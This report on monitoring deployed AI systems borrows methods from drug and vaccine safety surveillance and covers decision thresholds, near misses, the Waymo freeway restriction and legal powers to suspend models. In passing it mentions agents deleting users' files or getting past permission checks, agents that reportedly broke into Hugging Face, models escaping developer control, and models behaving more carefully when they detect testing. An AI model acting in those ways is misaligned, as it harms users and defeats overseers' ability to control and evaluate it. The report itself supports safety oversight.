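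Reviewers also have to consider explanations other than coincidence. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* lists five possible causes of an illness after vaccination: the vaccine itself, a quality defect, a mistake in giving the vaccine, anxiety about the injection, and coincidence. A report of an unwanted deletion could similarly result from the agent's model, a corrupted update, a wrong permission setting, a user's faulty memory, or another program.

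Doctors may also prescribe a drug for the first symptoms of a disease, which makes the drug look like the cause. Suling and Pigeot describe a check that compares the number of prescriptions before and after the event. The signal is suspect if more come after. Similarly, someone who has just lost a file might start the tidying agent to look for it, and the session times would show that the loss came first.

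The Uppsala process relies largely on the reports that raised the suspicion, so even its published signals are hypotheses. Norén and colleagues describe a fuller assessment that can also use clinical trials, health records and new safety studies. Testing the suspicion in a separate data source matters most when reports are incomplete or publicity has distorted them.

### RotaShield: a pause based on four babies

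In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected babies against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated babies had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. One of the 4,633 babies who did not get the vaccine had also developed it. The difference was not statistically significant, but officials asked for further monitoring.

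By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of the condition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) telephoned doctors and families for details, and X-rays had confirmed every case. Eight babies needed surgery to correct the blockage, and all 15 recovered.

The number of reports did not look high. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimates that babies had received 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and that 14 to 16 babies would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. The system had received 11 reports of cases within a week of a dose. Two small studies, however, suggested a rate much higher than chance would explain.

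| Source | Cases within a week of a dose | Rate in that week, per 100,000 infant-years |
|---|---|---|
| National reports | 11 | 38 |
| Northern California health plan | 1 | 314 |
| Minnesota hospitals | 3 | 292 |
| New York before the vaccine | Not applicable | 51 |

An infant-year is one baby followed for one year. The researchers in California and Minnesota searched hospital records for every case, whether or not a doctor suspected the vaccine, and both found a rate about six times New York's. But the two results were based on four babies, and the 95% interval for the relative risk in California ran from 0.7 to 50.

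The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 babies in the national reports fell ill three to seven days after a dose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors and parents are more likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that follows quickly.

CDC concluded that the data "suggest but do not establish a causal association". In July 1999 it nevertheless recommended postponing the vaccine until November. It expected more data within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so babies would lose little protection during a short pause.

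Later studies confirmed the danger. Davis reports that from 3 to 14 days after a dose, the risk was over 20 times as high as in unvaccinated babies. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, which more than 500,000 babies had received.

Datalink researchers later ran a sequential test on records from this period, and Suling and Pigeot report that it signalled after only 2,589 doses. Even at twenty times the usual risk, that many doses would cause only about one case in the following two weeks. A signal that early must have been based on cases in very few babies and would have needed confirmation. The researchers also already knew which harm to look for.

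### Menactra: vaccination continued

In 2005, regulators licensed Menactra, a vaccine against meningococcal disease, and officials recommended it for children aged 11 and 12. Reports soon arrived of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The syndrome is so rare that even this small cluster was worrying. A virus circulating at the time was another possible explanation.

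The Datalink had monitored Menactra since its release, so investigators did not have to set up a new study. The linked health records showed no signal then or over the next few weeks. Vaccination continued across the country. Davis calls the data reassuring but says a definitive answer required a much larger study.

Finding no cases could rule out only a large increase in risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the records covered 100,000 vaccinated children and that one child in 100,000 normally develops the syndrome each year. About 0.12 cases would be expected by chance in the six weeks after vaccination. If the vaccine doubled the risk, the records would still have a 79% chance of containing no cases. If it raised the risk twentyfold, as RotaShield did, that chance would be 10%.

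Small numbers can also make a risk look larger than it is. Gandhi and colleagues mention that early monitoring of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but this signal did not persist as monitoring continued. Only six of the 18 studies they reviewed followed the initial monitoring with a more rigorous evaluation.

### MMRV: the signal that held up

The MMRV vaccine protects against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) in one injection. In 2006, the federal advisory committee on vaccines said it preferred MMRV to separate MMR and chickenpox injections. The Datalink started weekly monitoring in 2007. After about 43,000 doses, its data suggested that febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) were twice as common 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after the separate injections. The committee heard this in February 2008 and dropped its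 preference.

*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* gives the fuller investigation, with about twice as many MMRV recipients. The researchers tried to eliminate several other explanations:

- **Coding errors.** Reviewers who did not know which vaccine each child had received read 451 medical charts. They confirmed febrile seizures in 87% of them, and the share was similar for both groups.
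- **A bad batch.** The largest health plan had used 113 batches, and the extra risk was not limited to particular ones.
- **An unrelated illness.** Seizures and visits to the doctor for fever both peaked 7 to 10 days after every vaccine that contained measles, but not after the chickenpox vaccine alone.
- **Differences between the groups.** Most of the comparison children had received their injections in earlier years, when doctors might have recorded seizures differently. The researchers therefore checked whether seizures after MMRV were especially likely to fall on days 7 to 10 instead of months later. A general difference in coding or in the children's health would affect all those days alike.

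The last check gave an odds ratio of 1.92, close to the main relative risk estimate of 1.98 (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). MMRV caused about one additional febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. CDC then recommended separate injections for a young child's first dose unless the parents preferred the combination.

The larger analysis included the children whose records had produced the signal, so it was only partly a new test. Its checks on the charts and the timing therefore add more evidence than its larger sample. The researchers also cite a separate study that found more febrile seizures 5 to 12 days after MMRV.

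### Rofecoxib: an early warning with two explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In June 2000 it received the results of a trial in over 8,000 arthritis patients. About 0.5% of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Either rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, and the comparison could not show which. The trial's published report favoured the second explanation.

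*Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that a 2002 analysis, which included previously unpublished data from FDA reports, found a significant increase in serious cardiovascular events with rofecoxib. The drug's label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib after 18 months, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

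Researchers have since tested whether routine monitoring could have found the harm. Suling and Pigeot describe a retrospective analysis of six years of records from about eight million members of US health plans. It applied MaxSPRT, a statistical test that can be repeated as data arrive, to rofecoxib, four other drugs with known harms, and two allergy drugs that served as negative controls. The test detected the known harms of four of the five drugs and produced no signal for either control. A different sequential method gave consistent results for rofecoxib in the same data.

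Two later studies estimate when the harm would have become visible. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared European health records with the World Health Organization's collection of reports. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' records and counted strokes and heart failure as well as heart attacks.

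| Data and comparison | When the harm became detectable | Estimated relative risk at that point |
|---|---|---|
| European health records, users against non-users | Third quarter of 2000 | 4.5 |
| British records, the same patients at different times | Two years after launch, in 2001 | 3.9 |
| British records, current users against past users | Three years after launch, in 2002 | 1.5 |
| Spontaneous reports | Last quarter of 2004 | No risk estimate possible |

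The earliest date is the least certain. Patadia and colleagues' method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and people who need strong painkillers for joint disease may have more heart attacks anyway. Their estimate later fell to about 2. They also say that delays in obtaining the records could have postponed detection by six months to a year.

The second estimate may be too high for another reason. Every patient in the British study had started rofecoxib before falling ill, and some of the earlier periods used for comparison may date from before the patients started the drug. Still, even the slowest of the three analyses of health records would have detected the harm about two years before the withdrawal.

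Spontaneous reports failed to reveal rofecoxib's heart attack risk because heart attacks are common in older people, and few doctors would suspect a painkiller. The World Health Organization's collection of reports received its first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib in late 2003. It eventually received 2,422, and 93% of them described heart attacks that happened before the drug's withdrawal. Most doctors and patients had made the connection only after the publicity about the withdrawal.

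However, Norén and colleagues point out that the European project that supplied Patadia's data found more false positives in health records than in case reports. For rofecoxib, health records would have been most useful as a second source. If heart attacks were also more common in rofecoxib users than in people taking neither drug, protection by naproxen could not be the whole explanation. Regulators could have begun looking for that evidence in 2000.

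### Known exposure and independent investigators

In all three vaccine cases, investigators could use records that showed who had received the vaccine and who had fallen ill, whether or not anyone had linked the two. The investigators worked for public agencies and health plans rather than the manufacturers. Similar records existed for rofecoxib, but nobody had joined them into a working network that could test the drug.

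An AI company can use its logs to check a signal that comes from complaints. If the signal comes from the logs, the company needs another source. It could use payments that customers dispute with their banks to check for unrequested purchases, and requests to restore a backup to check for deleted files. These records would also include harms that the company's classifier does not recognise.

The Datalink offers a way to give outsiders access without handing over private records. Davis explains that a central team sends the same program to each health plan, which runs it behind its own firewall and returns only the data needed. The weekly extracts contain five to ten variables. Investigators explore signals in more detail separately, so that this work doesn't slow the monitoring. An outside body could similarly send a program to several AI companies and get back counts of sessions and confirmed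 harms for each model version.

But an AI company, unlike a health plan, would be running that program on records of its own product's failures. Investigators would therefore have to check that the logs were complete. They could collect 50 complaints directly from users and ask the company to find the matching sessions. If it could find only 30, a low count in the logs would be weak evidence that failures were rare. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations of serious events would give such a team a natural role.

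### Replaying an AI incident

Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducing AI failures. Investigators can do this by restoring a copy of the user's folder, giving the same version of the agent the same instruction and tools, and seeing what it does. They can repeat the test thousands of times from the same starting point without risking anyone's files, whereas a patient's condition may change between two doses of a drug.

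Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators replay one complaint 1,000 times with each version of the file-tidying agent. The new version deletes the wanted file in 60 runs and the previous version in 20. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so the new version is about three times as likely to fail on this task. Investigators could then run the new model with the old instructions to find out which change was responsible.

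They need many runs because a language model's output usually varies from one run to the next. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, 20 replays have a 67% chance of missing it. A company that replays a complaint once, sees nothing wrong and closes the case will dismiss most real faults of this kind.

A successful replay shows that a version can cause a particular harm, but it doesn't show that the version is more dangerous overall. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on one task in 5,000, but on different tasks. If investigators replay only complaints about the new version, it will fail repeatedly and the old one won't fail at all. To compare the two fairly, they need to replay a random sample of all sessions. At two unwanted deletions per 10,000 sessions, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 20, or about 60 if the rate tripled. The company would need permission to keep copies of that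 many folders, or would have to build realistic artificial ones.

Replays also become less reliable when the original session involved a person, because the user's later messages responded to what the agent had said. If the agent replies differently in the replay, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense, and investigators have to invent the rest of the conversation. This is a much bigger problem for a long conversation with someone in distress than for an agent that receives one instruction and tidies a folder. No replay can show whether different replies would have left the person in distress better off.

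The copy may differ from the original in other ways. A website may have changed since the incident, or another company may have updated a tool that the agent used. The model might also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully. If a harm doesn't recur, investigators should check the copy before they blame the user. Logs of what each tool returned would let them replay those responses instead of calling the live service.

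A controlled test avoids some of these problems. The company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version during the same weeks, then checks both groups' sessions for harm in the same way. News coverage and changes in how people use the agent should affect both groups about equally. The test is similar to a drug trial, and software companies can set it up quickly. It suits deletions that users can undo. When staff already suspect permanent losses, they should run the test on copies, because a live test would knowingly expose half the users to the suspected fault.

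Both methods require the company to keep the old version in working order, including the model, its instructions and settings, the software around it and the tools it could use. If the company deletes a version when it releases the next one, it can't replay complaints that arrive later, and an outside investigator can't check its earlier replays.

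## Choosing how much evidence is enough to intervene

Investigators may need weeks to confirm a signal, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether people should keep using the product. That decision should depend partly on how bad the harm would be, the drawbacks of the response, and how likely the hazard was before the data arrived. Many teams would act as soon as a result passes the 5% significance level, but that level only limits how often a monitor raises a false alarm and doesn't reflect any of these factors.

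As an invented example, suppose a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, so an alarm is 16 times as likely from a harmful product as from a harmless one. If one product in ten is harmful, a product that sets off the alarm has a 64% chance of being harmful. If one in a thousand is harmful, the chance is 1.6%. Few people would want the same response in both cases, even though both alarms pass the same test.

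### Weighing a miss against a needless pause

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. C is the cost of acting when there is no hazard, and M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

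act when p > C ÷ (C + M)

In the invented case of the file-tidying agent, a needless pause would cost the company $100,000 and a miss would cost $2 million, or 20 times as much. The company should pause the agent if the probability of a real fault is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. This is close to 5% only by coincidence. The threshold would be 33% if a miss cost only twice as much as a needless pause, and 0.1% if it cost a thousand times as much.

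To find p, the company starts with the prior, which is the probability before the new evidence. If 1% of its past updates introduced a serious deletion fault, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The new evidence is six times as probable with a fault as without one, so the odds become 6 to 99 and the probability is 6 ÷ 105, or 5.7%. Pausing is then better than carrying on, even though the agent is probably harmless. If the evidence were only four times as probable with a fault as without one, the probability would be 3.9% and carrying on would be better.

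The prior is the easiest number to dispute. With the same evidence, a prior of 0.2% gives a probability of 1.2%, and a prior of 5% gives 24%. The company can run the calculation with the lowest and highest priors that its staff find believable. They need to settle the dispute only if the two results lead to different decisions. If one in ten of the company's past alarms was real, as in the early vaccine monitoring, 10% is already the probability after an alarm, and using it as the prior would count the alarm twice.

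M should include only the harm that acting now would prevent. If engineers expect an answer in two days, the choice is between pausing for two days and risking two more days of harm, so M should count the files that could be lost in those two days rather than over a year.

### Why MaxSPRT's ratio exaggerates the evidence

Putting a MaxSPRT result into this calculation overstates the evidence for a hazard whose size nobody knew in advance, because MaxSPRT uses the relative risk that best fits the data. For seven permanent losses against two expected, that relative risk is 3.5 and the log likelihood ratio is 3.77, which corresponds to inflated odds of about 43 to 1.

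The analyst should instead list plausible relative risks beforehand, calculate Wald's likelihood ratio for each, and average the ratios. The table gives equal weight to relative risks of 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 and starts from the 1% prior. All the figures are invented.

| Losses | Maximized ratio | Probability of a hazard | Averaged ratio | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 0.3 expected | 8.1 | 7.6% | 4.3 | 4.2% |
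| 7 against 2 expected | 43 | 30% | 22 | 18% |

In the first row, the maximized ratio would lead the company to pause the agent, while the averaged ratio leaves the probability below the 4.8% threshold. An e-process that splits its stake among several alternatives already produces an averaged ratio, so a team can use the stake directly as the ratio. With a 1% prior, a stake of $20 raises the probability of the hazard to 17%, not 95%.

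### A ladder of responses

The company can do many things short of a pause. The table continues the invented case, with costs in thousands of dollars. Each step includes the cheaper ones above it, and its net benefit is the harm it would prevent minus its cost.

| Step | Example | Cost if needless | Net benefit if the hazard is real | Better than nothing above | Better than the previous step above |
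|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Replay the complaints | 1 | 300 | 0.3% | |
| Closer monitoring | Check ten times as many sessions | 3 | 700 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Warning | Tell users to back up their files | 8 | 1,100 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Restriction | Block deletion in folders with no backup | 25 | 1,700 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Pause | Switch the agent off until engineers fix it | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% | 20% |
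| Withdrawal | Discontinue the agent | 2,000 | 2,100 | 49% | 95% |

At a probability of 5.7%, a pause is better than doing nothing, but a restriction is better still because it gives most of the benefit at a quarter of the cost. The company should pause only when the probability passes 20%. A team that considers only pausing or doing nothing will therefore overreact to weak evidence or persuade itself not to respond.

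Minor interventions need less evidence partly because the company can undo them. It can restrict an agent on its own servers within minutes and lift the restriction as quickly. A mistaken warning is harder to take back, since users may ignore the next one. A developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, because other people hold copies. Most interventions are no longer possible after such a release, so the developer needs the evidence beforehand.

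Abraham and colleagues pair each of their six incident phases with measures ranging from early-warning monitoring to audits and recertification, and Mengesha and colleagues similarly match responses to their trajectories. Both schemes depend mainly on how common a harm is and whether it is growing. Anyone using them still has to consider how much damage the harm would do and how much of a burden the response would impose.

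### A sample protocol

The company should write its thresholds down before launch. An invented protocol for permanent file loss might look like this:

| Trigger | Measure | Decision maker | Deadline | Condition for lifting the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed loss | Replay the session and read similar ones | Engineer on duty | 24 hours | Engineers find the cause, or 3,000 replays produce no loss |
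| Hazard probability above 2.8%, or two losses with the same cause | Block deletion in folders with no backup | Head of safety | 4 hours | A corrected version completes 3,000 varied test deletions without a loss |
| Hazard probability above 20% | Pause the agent | Head of safety or a named deputy | 2 hours | The same test, and approval from a reviewer outside the product team |
| The agent gets past its permission check | Pause the agent | Automatic, with review by the engineer on duty | Immediate | Engineers explain the failure, repair the check and test it |

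Under this protocol, seven losses against two expected would lead to a restriction, because 18% is just short of the threshold for a pause. If a deadline passes without a decision, the measure should take effect anyway, so that a manager who dislikes a pause can't prevent it by not answering messages. Anyone who decides against a measure should record the reason. The company should review each restriction every two weeks or so, since a busy team can easily leave a needless one in place for months.

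### Harms that must not happen even once

An agent that controls equipment in a chemical plant might release a toxic gas, and nobody can wait for a few such events to compare them with an expected count. The decision rule still applies, but it is hard to use. If a miss does a million times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold for pausing is a probability of about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of a new kind of disaster that precisely. An analyst could therefore use the rule to justify pausing almost anything or never pausing, depending on how nervous or confident they are.

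For hazards like this, it makes more sense to require the people who want to run the system to show that the risk is low enough before the agent gets access to the equipment. The company should also limit what the agent can do, however good the statistics look. Abraham and colleagues suggest something similar, with "immutable safety rules" for harms that involve critical infrastructure or vulnerable people.

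A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect. If a harm occurs at a rate of r per session, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n sessions with no events, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A million sessions without a disaster are compatible with a rate of three per million, which could mean 300 disasters a year if the agent runs 100 million sessions a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million, the company would need 300 million clean sessions, or three years of use at that volume.

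The same rule explains why the protocol uses 3,000 tests, which support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, a company would replace the 3 in the rule with 4.6.

These limits assume that somebody would have noticed every event. If the company notices only half of them, a million clean sessions are compatible with six disasters per million. The sessions must also be independent and resemble future use. If a thousand users each repeat one task a thousand times, those million sessions provide evidence about little more than a thousand tasks.

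### Counting near misses

A company that can't wait for a disaster can count the events that could lead to one. Suppose the file-tidying agent tries to erase a folder with no backup 40 times per million sessions, and a permission check stops all but one in 100 of these attempts (the figures are invented). The expected rate of permanent loss is then 0.4 per million sessions, and a million sessions without a loss would be too few to show that the rate is that low. But if an update triples the attempts to 120 per million, the company will see the change quickly, probably before anyone has lost a file.

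The accuracy of this estimate depends on the failure rate used for the permission check. To support a rate of one in 100, engineers need about 300 tests without a failure, and the tests must resemble the real attempts. The check may also fail more often when the agent goes wrong, since a misleading folder name, for example, might confuse both. If the check fails in one in ten of those cases, the rate of permanent loss is four per million, ten times the first estimate.

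Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Safety specialists disagree about how well near misses predict serious accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there are about 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety programmes took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

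Critics reply that the ratio varies from one hazard to another, and that some disasters have causes that rarely produce a minor injury. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe. The number of workers who slip or cut themselves is a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow.

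Critics rightly object to totals that mix unrelated events. A minor event is a useful precursor if one more failure would have turned it into the major one. A blocked deletion is a useful precursor to permanent file loss because the files would have been lost if the block had failed. A rude reply is not a useful precursor to help with a weapon, since no single further failure would have turned one into the other. If a company adds all its complaints together, a fall in rude replies could hide a rise in blocked deletions.

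### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's driverless taxi service because of incidents that had injured nobody. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept driving on city streets.

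Waymo's overall record is good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) repeats the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 271 million miles. This implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

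A danger confined to construction zones would barely change driverless cars' average crash rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 0.7. If the driverless cars were a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers on one mile in every 10,000, their average would rise only to 0.74. So we can't tell from the average whether the cars are safe around construction workers.

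The history of the fault is more informative. Claims Journal reports that federal regulators cited 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in April and May, and that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after incidents on 18 May. A popular video had made the police encounter well known, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

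A recurrence after a repair is strong evidence that the repair failed. If an official had been 80% confident that the fix worked, and new incursions were ten times as likely if it had failed, a new incursion would raise the probability of failure from 20% to 71%. These figures are invented, but a much lower ratio would still have justified a restriction. The lack of injuries is not very reassuring. Even if all 13 earlier incursions were harmless, the chance that the next would hurt someone could still be as high as about one in five, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

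The restriction also creates a safety risk, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's figures imply about three additional injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of Waymo, though this is probably too high for freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. The DMV limited this risk by leaving the city service alone. Restricting freeway service was reasonable on this evidence, but suspending the whole service would have been hard to defend.

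Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". To check that, outsiders would need to know how many construction zones its cars had handled correctly.

The condition for lifting the restriction is the weakest part of the decision. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has given no timeline. "Reliably" could mean 300 encounters with construction zones without a failure, which would support a failure rate below 1%, or 3,000, which would support a rate below 0.1%. If the DMV published a number, Waymo would know what it had to show, and the public could judge whether the requirement was too strict or too lenient.

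### Legal powers to restrict AI systems

California can respond to driverless cars in stages. Sierra Daily News describes rules that let local officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. Under the same rules, a company whose cars enter anyway may face a permit restriction or suspension. The powers over general-purpose AI models differ much more in who decides and what they have to show.

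| Power | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| California's power over driverless cars | The DMV | In Waymo's case, its own finding of an imminent hazard |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Anthropic's draft bill, not law | A federal court | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. It doesn't need a judge's approval first, although a developer can go to court afterwards. A concern can be serious and substantiated when the probability of harm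 is well below 50%, so the Commission can follow the decision rule. But the Act doesn't specify what probability or number of incidents would meet the standard, so developers can't tell in advance how much evidence would be enough.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, sets a much higher bar. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve either over $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

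*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the decision rule's terms, judges would have to weigh C but not M. The draft partly makes up for this by covering only catastrophic cases, in which M is always large.

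Suppose that needlessly blocking a model for a month would cost $100 million and a miss would cost $1 billion. The rule then favours blocking when the probability of disaster is above 9%. American civil courts ordinarily require a claim to be more likely true than not, a 50% threshold that makes sense when both kinds of error are equally bad. The government would have to prove only that a risk exists, not that the disaster will happen, so a judge might still act on a fairly low probability of disaster. The word "imminent" is probably the bigger obstacle, because a cluster of near misses can show that a safeguard is failing without showing when the failure will cause harm.

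A serious argument for involving a court is that a government might block a model to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

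Congress could let the department restrict a model for a short period, such as two weeks, on its own finding, and require a court's approval to extend the restriction. The government could then act before finishing its investigation, and a mistaken or malicious order would soon expire.

Another bill, introduced in the House after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which critics of Anthropic's draft prefer, would require independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

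### Early action and costly false alarms

The case for acting early is stronger for AI than for many other products, because a faulty update can reach every user on the same day and the company can often reverse a restriction just as fast. The people who decide also tend to underestimate the harm from waiting, because the company pays for a pause while its users suffer most of the harm from a miss. If the file-tidying company would bear only $200,000 of the $2 million cost of a miss, its own interest would favor a threshold of 33% for pausing the agent, instead of 4.8%. Making the company liable for the full harm would make the two thresholds equal. Without that liability, someone who isn't responsible for the product's sales should set the threshold.

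False alarms do harm that is easy to leave out of C, the cost of a pause. When the probability is 4.8%, about 20 of every 21 pauses are needless. Staff who have sat through ten needless pauses will look for reasons to skip the eleventh, which may be the real one. Customers who depend on the agent may switch to a rival with fewer safeguards or poorer logs. A company should include these effects in C, which raises the threshold, and use the cheaper steps on the ladder more often.

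Penalties can also discourage reporting. Companies can easily leave near misses unrecorded, so a regulator that responds to every reported one with a pause will soon receive fewer reports. It would do better to respond to a prompt report with an inquiry, and save harsher measures for companies that hide near misses or fail to fix the underlying fault.

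## Monitoring models that change before evidence accumulates

Drug monitoring works partly because a drug stays the same while evidence about it builds up. The rofecoxib tablets that patients took in 2004 contained the same molecule as those in the 2000 trial, so four years of evidence applied to the same product. An AI agent combines a model, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools and safeguards, and the developer can change any of them at any time. Users' behavior can also change. Someone who has watched the file-tidying agent work well for months may stop checking what it deletes, which raises the risk of permanent loss even if the software stays the same.

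### One developer's changes in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show how fast models change. They list 16 new models, launched on 13 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026. The Opus line had five launches, 42 to 70 days apart, with an average gap of 57 days.

Old models remain available for a while after their successors arrive. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight retirements in 2026, including Opus 4.1, which lasted exactly a year. In early December, 16 models were fully supported, and Anthropic had promised to keep each for at least a year after its launch. A business that builds an agent on one of these models can therefore keep using it for much longer than 57 days, if it is willing to forgo newer ones.

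A model's name doesn't identify everything that affects its behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can. Other Anthropic pages describe further changes that users could not detect from the model's name.

| Part of the system | Change in 2026 | Possible effect on incident counts |
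|---|---|---|
| Default settings | From 4 March, the coding agent Claude Code reasoned less by default | More mistakes by the same model |
| System prompt | On 16 April, Claude Code gained a limit on the length of replies | A change in several models at once |
| Routing | From June, Opus 4.8 answered some questions that users put to Fable 5 | Incidents filed under the wrong model |
| Safeguards | From 10 September, developers could let a server approve an agent's actions | Fewer actions that wait for a person |
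| Tools | From 7 October, a web tool opened only addresses that had already appeared in the session | Fewer leaks of private data |

The first two changes contributed to a month of complaints that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three causes. The company restored the old default setting on 7 April. On 10 April it fixed a bug, introduced on 26 March, that made the agent forgetful by repeatedly discarding its earlier reasoning. It removed the length limit on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

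Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The engineers had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, and their own tests did not reproduce the problems. The length limit took effect the same day Opus 4.7 arrived, so an analyst who sorted complaints by date might have blamed the new model, although the limit made Opus 4.6 worse too. These were failures of quality, not safety, but a rise in unwanted deletions could also reach different users at different times and be as hard to recognize.

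### The cost of starting again with every version

Suppose the file-tidying agent runs 50,000 sessions a month (the figures here are invented). At one permanent loss per 100,000 sessions, the company expects 0.5 losses a month if the agent adds no risk. Its earlier MaxSPRT plan, which runs up to 10 expected losses and needs at least three actual losses for a signal, has a 73% chance of detecting a doubled risk. When a signal does come, it takes about eight months on average, according to Kulldorff and Silva's tables. A company that updated its agent at the pace of the Opus line would be on its fifth version by then.

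If the company releases a new version every two months and restarts the test each time, it expects only one loss per version. A signal requires three losses in roughly the first seven weeks or four by the end of the second month. An agent that doubled the risk would cause only two on average over those two months.

| True relative risk | Chance of a signal, one version (1 expected loss) | Chance of a signal, one long test (10 expected losses) |
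|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13% | 32% |
| 2 | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 47% | 99% |
| 4 | 67% | Nearly 100% |

Restarting also creates more false alarms, because every new test has a 5% chance of one. With six tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If all six versions doubled the risk, at least one test would signal 80% of the time, but the 26% false alarm rate is five times what the company intended.

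To bring the yearly false alarm rate back to 5%, the company would have to lower the rate for each version's test to about 0.85%. It could do this by raising an alarm only after five losses in two months. That rule would catch a doubled risk in only 5% of the versions that had it. Even if every version had it, the rule would catch it in only 28% of years.

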